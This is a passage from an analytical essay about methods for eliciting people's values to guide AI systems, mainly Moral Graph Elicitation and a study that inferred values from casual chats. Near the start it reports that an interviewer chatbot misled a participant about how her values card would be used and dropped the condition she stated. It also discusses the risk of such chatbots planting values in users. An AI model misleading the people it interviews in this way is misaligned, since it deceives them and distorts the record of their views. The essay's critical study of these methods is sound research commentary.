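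The chatbot then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where the beliefs guide decisions. She accepted this only for Christian users, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When she still objected, it asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot didn't add this condition to the card and thanked her for submitting it.

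The interview moved from a slogan to her own experience, but the card is a poor record of what she said. She never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omits her fear, her concern for others, and a conditional preference she stated three times. The chatbot also misled her about how the card would be used. The researchers were collecting values for a model that would serve everyone.

### When two people both say "honesty"

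A good card can still distinguish between values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all be called honesty. Suppose a friend of the renter has just signed a lease and asks three people whether it was a mistake. The last column shows what each might say.

| Card | What the person attends to | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about their own claims, and the line between fact and speculation | "I've never lived in that area, so I can't be sure." |
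| Honest Exchange | Precise wording, and openings for the other person to share their view | "The rent looks high to me. What made you choose it?" |
| Embodied Authenticity | Bodily sensations that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying | "I'd hate living there." |

A system that stored only the word "honesty" would treat these people as agreeing. It might also infer a contradiction when someone who holds the second value hesitates to give a blunt verdict, even though that person is still being honest in the sense that matters to them.

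### Judging which value is wiser

The second half of the method compares values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. The wiser value either clarifies what really mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

This is hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 turns each comparison into a story. One question in the trial came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and two of the resulting cards were Inspiring Discipline and Igniting Curiosity. GPT-4 first wrote what both values were really about (achievement and personal growth), then what the second one clarified, and then how each item on the first card would change. It used these notes to write a story about someone who forced themselves through routines until they were exhausted,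 then found during a conversation about astronomy that curiosity took them further. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser.

If most voters said yes and few thought the change went the wrong way, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. Some pairs have no arrow. For example, participants considered neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment the better value, because each is important in its own way.

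The researchers ranked the values in each context using PageRank, an algorithm first developed for web pages. Suppose ten people judge value A wiser than B, ten judge D wiser than A, and ten judge C wiser than E. A simple count gives A, C and D ten votes each. PageRank passes credit from each value to those judged wiser, so D also benefits from the votes for A. With the usual settings, D scores about 2.6 times as much as a value with no votes, while A and C score about 1.9 times as much. This method assumes that if A improves on B and D improves on A, then D also improves on B. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more testing.

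They hope that PageRank will bring out the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and they most often expressed the value Informed Autonomy (22%). As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

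### What happens to contradictions

Klingefjord and colleagues think that many conflicts between values are illusory. Sometimes one side is only a slogan, and the value behind it doesn't conflict with anything. Sometimes the two values apply in different contexts. If the conflict is real, a third value may balance the two. If nobody can find one, the researchers leave the pair out of the graph.

The same steps could help the renter. Quiet and a short journey may matter to her on different days, or an interview might reveal that she wants both for the same reason, to have unhurried evenings. With that value in mind, the chatbot could search for something new, such as a flat near her office with a bedroom at the back. Such a flat may not exist, and she might still have to give something up.

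Each participant in the trial picked one question and was interviewed about it, so the conflicts in the graph are between different people's values. The trial didn't test whether the interview helps someone who contradicts themselves, and this is still unknown.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The Meaning Alignment Institute, the researchers' own organisation, reported the first results in *OpenAI x DFT* in October 2023. OpenAI funded the work. The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Besides the questions about abortion and parenting, they could choose one about which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

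| Outcome | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had ended up in a fair position | 89% |
| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |

People whose first reply was ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation did better on every relevant survey question. This is good evidence that people liked the interviews, but people could also like an interview that recorded their values inaccurately.

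The 89% figure for fairness covers only the position of each participant's own value, not the whole graph. Participants saw their value next to two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, and said whether its position was fair. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe what appears to be the same figure as the share of people who put the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe it as agreement that both the process and its output were fair.

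It is also unclear how specific the cards were. When a new card closely matched an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card instead. About 485 people reached a card and only 85 cards remained, so roughly 400 people got a card based on someone else's interview. In a check on this merging, 95% felt their card represented them well. They may have shared these values, or the cards may have been broad enough to suit almost anyone.

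Another result can be read in the same two ways. Participants saw a mixture of cards and selected the ones that would be wise to apply to their question. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But a card that suits abortion advice and homework equally well may be too general to settle either question. Asking people to rate cards picked at random would have helped distinguish these explanations.

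Participants gave all these ratings during the process or right after it, and Klingefjord and colleagues report no follow-up interviews. A participant might produce a different card two weeks later and endorse it just as strongly, much as people in the kidney studies reversed some of their choices.

The trial also didn't test whether a card predicts what its owner chooses. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a well-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, and notes that circumstances or a competing value can keep people from acting on their values. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't prove that a card is wrong, since the renter may value quiet but be unable to afford it. But a card that never improved predictions about her would be of little use to the chatbot.

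Researchers could test both properties by interviewing the same people twice, a few weeks apart, and having independent judges match up the cards. They could then have a model predict each person's later choices with that person's own card, with a stranger's card and with no card.

### Values inferred from casual conversation

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, compared the values a language model inferred from people's chats with the people's own survey answers. They also avoided asking about values in the chats. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for an average of 24 days with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 that acted as a curious friend. Each sent an average of 159 messages, on subjects from gaming to burnout. They also completed a standard survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, rating from 1 to 6 how well each of 57 descriptions fitted them. A language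 model then answered the survey on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for each answer.

The model matched people's own ratings exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because random guesses on a six-point scale come within one point of random answers 44% of the time. Always guessing 4 would be that close half the time if people's answers were evenly spread, and more often if they clustered in the middle.

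In interviews lasting up to two hours, participants compared a chart of the values from their own survey with one based on the model's answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart from their survey and five preferred the model's. By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values.

Another part of the study shows why endorsement scores need a baseline. Models answered questions on each participant's behalf, including one about what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, again from 1 to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged about 4.8, but answers based on randomly chosen values averaged 3.6. Some people gave the random answers middling scores for sounding "nice" or being general enough to fit anyone. The 89.1% in the moral graph trial has no such baseline.

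People also changed their view of themselves after reading the model's reasons. One man had given a 5 to the statement that it is important to him that his country is secure and stable. The model gave it a 2 on his behalf because the subject had never come up in his chats, with the explanation that it was "not really something I think about". He replied, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have learned something about himself, but the model's only evidence of indifference was that he hadn't mentioned the subject. Two other participants decided that they had misread survey questions and that the model's interpretation was better. They may well have been right, though a persuasive explanation could have produced the same reaction.

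Other participants disputed the model's conclusions about them. The model concluded that one man didn't care about wealth, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. He called the connection "super forced". One woman had described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed by others. She had given herself a 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

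Yun and colleagues note that they measured how accurate the portraits seemed to people rather than how accurate they were. They also warn that such a system can turn a temporary state into a lasting profile. Someone who chats mainly during exams may get a portrait of a person under stress, and then start to see themselves that way. To make people less likely to accept a portrait uncritically, they suggest showing the reasons for and against each inference and the messages it came from.

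### Whose value is on the card?

A language model writes the values card, so the value on it may come from the model rather than the participant. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants can edit a card until they are satisfied. They also argue that values are hard to make up, because people learn what to pay attention to only by living by a value. *Our Tech*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's short description of its chatbot interviewer, says the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or finding a value that merely sounds good, but it describes no test of this. A simple test would be to count how many items on each card the participant had mentioned before the chatbot did. The feelings of loyalty and blessing on the "Religious Adherence" card would not count, because the participant had not mentioned them first.

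The Meaning Alignment Institute also concedes that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and says the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. The resulting card may describe the person accurately but fail to explain the opinion they started with.

Edelman and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the method, make a similar criticism of systems that store values as ordinary text. They say that after a long conversation, it is hard to distinguish what users would have reported themselves from suggestions they accepted. They think a stricter definition of values protects against this. The definition does keep slogans and passing wishes off the cards, but a suggestion from the chatbot can still fit it.

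That definition is open to dispute, since philosophers disagree about what values are. Edelman and colleagues answer that their approach works like a grammar, which constrains the form of a sentence but not what anyone says with it. Their answer has some merit, because any method that records values has to decide what counts as one. Li adds that values recorded with their reasons are easier to evaluate than bare preferences.

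But this grammar does rule some things out. The woman in the abortion interview may follow a commandment simply because God gave it, with no more personal value beneath it. Under the top-ranked value in her part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the user's relationship with their faith and conscience. She might see that as a different view of religion rather than a wiser version of her own.

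The word "wiser" can hide disagreements like this one. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71 possible arrows had enough votes, and that voters disagreed too much about the direction of only 2 of them. But GPT-4 had selected the pairs and written every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know how much. They could find out by showing half the participants the reverse story, in which someone tires of following their curiosity and discovers the rewards of discipline. If most of those participants called that person wiser too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

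The institute also reports that Republicans and Democrats with different values often agreed that a third value was wiser than either of their own. It supports this with cases it found by searching the data for a Republican and a Democrat who had voted that way. These cases show that such agreement is possible, but not how common it is.

*Full-Stack Alignment* describes the original trial but reports no new one. Edelman and colleagues call this general approach to values "still mostly theoretical", with few working systems. They list two open questions: whether values collected this way can guide an AI system in ways users would endorse, and how to tell real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation.
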